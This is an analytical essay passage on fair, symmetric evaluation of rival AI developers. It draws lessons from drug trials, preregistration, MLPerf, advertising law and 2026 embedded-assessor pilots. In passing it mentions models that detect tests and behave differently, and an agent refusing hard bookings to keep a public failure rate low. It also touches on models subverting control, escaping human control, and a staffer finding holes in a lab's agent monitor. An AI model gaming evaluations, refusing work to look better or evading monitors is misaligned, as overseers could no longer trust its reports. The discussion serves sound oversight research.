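Whether copying a rival's weak safeguards adds to the total risk depends on the kind of harm. Bad health advice is likely to hurt more people as more people receive it, even if many already get bad advice elsewhere. A second model with weak safeguards could help a criminal who doesn't know about the rival's model, finds it hard to switch to, or combines two models with different strengths. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost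 2%.

Williams and colleagues mention the 2025 exchange as an example of collaboration that could help companies judge each other. It would have been of limited use for these clauses, because both companies had switched off some of the safeguards they would need to compare.

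## Rules and institutions that hold both sides to one standard

Drug companies have tested their products against competitors' for decades. Researchers have measured how much the sponsor's interest affects the results, and what happened when the rules got stricter. Nobody has measured either for AI, so medicine is the best guide to what similar rules might achieve.

### Trials that the sponsor's drug wins

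In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres and colleagues collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports. The researchers removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of the sponsored trials, then asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors judged that 90% of these trials favoured the sponsor's drug.

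A company can get this result without faking data by giving its own drug at the best dose and the rival's at a poor one, much as an AI developer can choose a harness that suits its own model. It can also choose which patients to admit, or describe a mixed result favorably in the abstract. Some of the contradictory findings may even be accurate, because if one drug controls symptoms better and another causes less weight gain, each company will want to pay for a trial that measures its own drug's advantage.

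Johnsen and Jørgensen (2008), in *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, described the existing reviews as inconclusive about which drug doctors should choose. Two years later Johnsen, Kroken and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of second-generation antipsychotics*, noted that there was still no clear recommendation. They randomly assigned 213 patients in a Norwegian hospital to one of four drugs to compare them.

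The sponsor's advantage is smaller across medicine as a whole. A Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independent trials reported favourable results, about 64% of industry trials would.

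Companies may put their money into better drugs, which would explain some of this but not the circular results among antipsychotics. Lundh and colleagues found that industry trials did about as well as others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, so a reader with a checklist would probably miss the problem. An earlier Cochrane analysis of 48 papers, described in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, found that industry trials were also less likely to report harms. The 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to confirm this.

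*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80% of 106 with mixed funding. Both rates are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

### What happened after registration

Trial registration requires researchers to state publicly, before they have results, which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit. All 25 later trials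 had registered, and only 2 (8%) found one.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the drop. Placebos were used in 64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones, so a shift toward the harder test of comparing new drugs with effective old ones is unlikely to explain it. Less company money can't easily explain it either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had company funding or free drugs. The most direct evidence is that 12 of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the one they had registered. If neither of the two successful trials was among those 12, then 14 of 25 (56%) could have announced a success under the old rules, which is close to the earlier rate.

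Among trials whose listed outcomes included deaths or events such as strokes, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. So the difference doesn't seem to come from the earlier trials' greater use of indirect measures, such as artery width or weight loss, which might be easier to improve.

Still, registration probably didn't cause the whole drop. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is only about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Reaching 57% by chance would take more than 30 outcomes. Five of the earlier trials also reported fewer deaths, so some of those drugs presumably worked. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries by 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that regulators were approving fewer new heart drugs. All the later trials had registered and none of the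 earlier ones had, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

Researchers can also register one outcome and report another, and registration reveals this only if someone compares the report with the registered plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did so for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

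### Registering AI tests

Firm A could register a test of its booking agent by specifying the 500 trips, the definition of success and the number of attempts, and promising to publish the result whatever it was. It could then no longer report only the best of five tests or stop when it liked the score. But it could still look harder for grading errors among its own agent's failures than among B's, unless the plan also included rules for handling such errors.

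Preregistration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine because AI tests are cheap and quick. A developer can run a benchmark overnight and register it in the morning, already knowing the result, whereas a drug company can't secretly run a trial on 5,000 patients before registering it.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to hold the test questions and publish a log of every run. ARC Prize keeps one set of games unpublished, so developers can't try those games in private. Arena could publish such a log for its leaderboard, since it knows how many variants each developer has tested. Developers could still practise on similar questions, which is harmless if the practice really improves the model.

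There is no evidence yet on whether preregistration works for AI evaluations, because hardly anyone does it. The preregistration field in Evaluation Cards, a collection of 102,000 published results, is empty.

### Blind graders and mixed panels

Blind grading is meant to reduce unequal scrutiny. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Most of these assessors had no product to sell, so a developer's own graders might exaggerate more.

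Hiding names is not enough when language models are the graders, because a judge can favour its own style without recognising it. A mixed panel reduces the effect of this bias. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers 2.94 places higher than the other seven judges did, but on a panel of all eight, its vote would raise its average rank by only 0.37 places. Removing Sol from the panel when its own answers are graded would eliminate that gain. GPT-5.6 Terra could still favour Sol as a model from the same family, so it is safer to exclude the whole family.

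*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards related models, and cost less than a seventh as much. A panel can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as a liking for long answers, and a developer that knows which models are on the panel can train its own model to score well with them. Blinding also doesn't correct for bias introduced by whoever chose the questions.

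### A common harness that rivals inspect

Chip makers face the same temptations as AI developers. In 2018, researchers and companies created MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software that MLCommons, an industry consortium, now runs. In the training tests, each company measures how long its system takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy.

MLPerf has two divisions. In the *closed division*, everyone must use the same model and may change only certain settings, so differences in results mostly reflect the hardware and the software that drives it. In the *open division*, companies may use a different model or method as long as they solve the same task. This resembles the choice between ARC Prize's Standard harness and its Provider Adapter, except that MLPerf keeps the two sets of results separate.

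Training times vary by chance, so the rules that Mattson and colleagues (2020) describe in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* required a company to run image tests five times and most others ten, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. This kept a company from advertising its luckiest run, which it could do if the rules accepted the best result from any number of runs.

Companies submit their results and code by the same deadline. They then inspect one another's entries and file objections, which a review committee settles before MLCommons publishes anything. During the review of training results, a company may also adopt a rival's better settings and rerun its own test. This is a good answer to the problem of neglected baselines that Wen and colleagues found in comparisons of optimizers. If the inventor of a new optimizer had run AdamW at a bad learning rate, a rival would have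 good reason to correct it before publication.

In MLPerf's first round of tests for running trained models, the review found about 40 issues among roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released 166 of the results (Reddi et al., 2020). Some entries had missed the accuracy or speed requirements, and some companies had misread the rules. Nobody knows how many errors the review missed, but scores published in a press release would have had no such check.

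A company can still choose which MLPerf tests to enter, skip them all if it expects to lose, or withdraw a result before publication. It can also put great effort into making its chips fast on the few models tested. And MLPerf measures speed, which is easier for people to agree on than intelligence or safety.

### Tests that opponents design together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together and say in advance what each possible result would mean. This can remove most of the differences in the standards applied to each side, because both can object to the evidence, the conditions and the stopping rule before anyone knows who benefits.

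Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had a dispute of this kind in the 1980s. Erez had found that people worked harder towards goals they had helped to set, and Latham had found that it made no difference. They ran joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator and published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how each had presented assigned goals. Latham's experimenters explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's just told people what it was. They had been testing different things under the same name, as happens when two laboratories run one benchmark in different harnesses.

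Other attempts have settled less. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant still put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The participants learned more about why they disagreed, but many of the events that would settle the question were decades away.

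Firms A and B have an easier question, because they could agree on 500 trips this week and have the answer next week. They might refuse because one would have to publish a loss. They could also agree on a test that makes them both look good and leaves out a third firm, or the loser could object afterwards that the trips were unrepresentative. The agreement should therefore specify which result would make each firm withdraw its advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange was a cooperative version of this, but each company designed its own tests, and neither said beforehand what would count as losing.

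### One form for everyone

Governments can also require all companies to report the same facts in the same format, including how much their systems are used. California's new rules for self-driving cars move in this direction by requiring companies to report total mileage.

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehave, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Those counts will be hard to compare unless developers also report how many tasks their models attempted. They also need to report how much of the models' activity was checked, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

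Evidence on public grading in other industries is mixed. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness to the policy. Ho and colleagues (2019) later found the same fall in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak across southern California just before the grades arrived may explain the fall in both places. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that report cards for heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania led surgeons and hospitals to prefer healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. An AI firm with a public failure rate could similarly have its agent refuse difficult bookings.

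### Challenging a rival's advertisement

Comparative-advertising law already covers many claims that AI developers make about each other, though the details depend on the country and on who brings the case. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

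A competitor can also sue under the federal Lanham Act. It usually has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser had no evidence. But if the advertiser says that tests prove the claim, the competitor can win by showing that they don't. The National Advertising Division, an industry body, runs a cheaper process in which the advertiser has to produce its evidence, but taking part is voluntary. European Union law requires advertisers to compare products objectively, on relevant features that people can verify.

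These rules come close to a symmetric standard. Since 1979, the FTC's policy has been that industry codes shouldn't require stronger proof for claims that name a competitor than for claims that don't. Competitors also have a strong motive to check each other's claims, as they do in MLPerf. If A compared its agent's score in its own harness with B's score in a standard harness and didn't disclose the difference, B could object to that specific omission.

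American courts generally treat a vague boast like "the best assistant ever made" as puffery, which no reasonable buyer relies on, so the law gives A a reason to replace a checkable number with a slogan. A lawsuit can also take longer than a model stays on sale, and B may not want a judge to look at its own tables. Companies can also restrict checking by contract. Some database makers have long used licence terms, known as DeWitt clauses, that forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Individual cases show that challengers can stop particular claims, but not whether AI comparisons are more honest as a result.

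### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can examine things that rivals and customers never see, such as unreleased models and internal logs. In late 2026 several AI developers began letting assessors work inside their companies, on terms that vary widely.

In February and March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and had no right to approve the final publication. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that each company could redact its own information, and could withdraw without anyone being told at any point before it approved that information. If a company with bad findings withdrew this way, the remaining companies would look better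 than the industry as a whole.

The terms were stricter a few months later. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company supplied equipment and desks for six people. The article also quotes Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

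There is some evidence that METR uses its position. In May it published a review that found one of Anthropic's risk reports hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the report (METR, 2026). A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

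A third case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who saw only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

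Readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that these redactions were made. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate of the speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. With a range that wide, who chooses the method matters a lot, and readers would need the redacted evidence to choose for themselves.

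### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI also set rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes.

The assignments are quite different. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

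On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it doesn't keep that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the same complaint from many safety researchers.

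By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about the scope. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers were concerned Apollo might be unable to reach any definite finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. They know about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement might have forbidden.

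### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

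| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; AI companies give it free use of their models | METR's donors, for its part of the work | Each company hires its own |
| Who picks the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who picks the tests | Mainly METR, within the access it gets | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope | No common tests in the dated commitments |
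| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact, and can ask for delays | No rule in the dated commitments |
| Same test for rival firms | No | No | Not required |

METR is the most financially independent of these assessors. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it depends on the companies for access. In its four-company pilot, it admitted that the need for good relationships had affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

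An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects how accurately they report. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other people re-check some of their readings, and later added a bonus for accuracy. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the changes were tested together, the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

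The accord's signatories could copy the whole arrangement by paying into one fund that assigned the auditors. Currently, each of the six can hire a different auditor who uses a different method, and all six can announce that they passed. A pollution auditor also has a legal limit to measure against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that AI auditors have nothing like this. Companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

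None of these arrangements yet lets anyone compare two companies. METR's pilot came closest. METR asked the same questions about four companies in the same month, but says it tried not to invite comparisons, which probably helped keep all four in the pilot.

### The designs side by side

In this table, "yes" means that a design would close the gap if everyone followed it.

| Design | Evidence admitted | Scrutiny | Stopping | Test conditions | Disclosure | Best evidence that it works |
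|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration and publication of all results | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Heart trials before and after 2000 |
| Blind grading and mixed panels | No | Yes | No | No | No | Medical trials with both kinds of assessor |
| Common harness with rival review | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Errors that MLPerf's reviewers found |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Individual cases, with mixed results |
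| Compulsory reports with exposure | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Mixed results in other industries |
| Comparative-advertising law | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Individual cases |
| Outside assessors | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | The Gujarat pollution audits |

The cheapest useful option for firms A and B would probably be to agree on a test in advance and have a third party run it with blind graders. Compulsory reports cover what the agents do for real customers, which a test can't. Advertising law is mainly useful afterwards, if one of the firms misquotes the result.

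### The case against uniform standards

Equal treatment can be expensive. Six Apollo staff working for four months amounts to two person-years, and that covers one set of questions at one company. Doing the same at all six signatories of the accord would take 12 person-years, and the companies would have replaced the models by then. A large developer can absorb such costs more easily than a startup, so a rule that treats them identically may protect the large developer from competition.

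When a test is fixed, developers can also train their systems specifically to pass it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Some AI models already state in their output that they might be in a test, and they may behave differently when they do. Changing the questions often, or keeping them secret, makes this kind of gaming harder. But it also makes it harder for rivals to find errors in the test, and letting them do so was the best feature of MLPerf's open review. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of questions once it is no longer in use.

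The most serious objection is that a single standard can ignore important differences, such as whether a model sets patients' drug doses or books flights, or whether users can download it and run it without its maker's filters. Cotra's argument is also a reason for caution about a single standard, because one that governments fix before the science is ready could make every company measure the same wrong thing.

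A rule can allow for such differences as long as it states them before anyone knows whom they will help. A rule that downloadable models must be tested without filters applies to Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI alike whenever they release one, while a rule that Chinese models must be tested without filters does not, even if it would cover many of the same models today.
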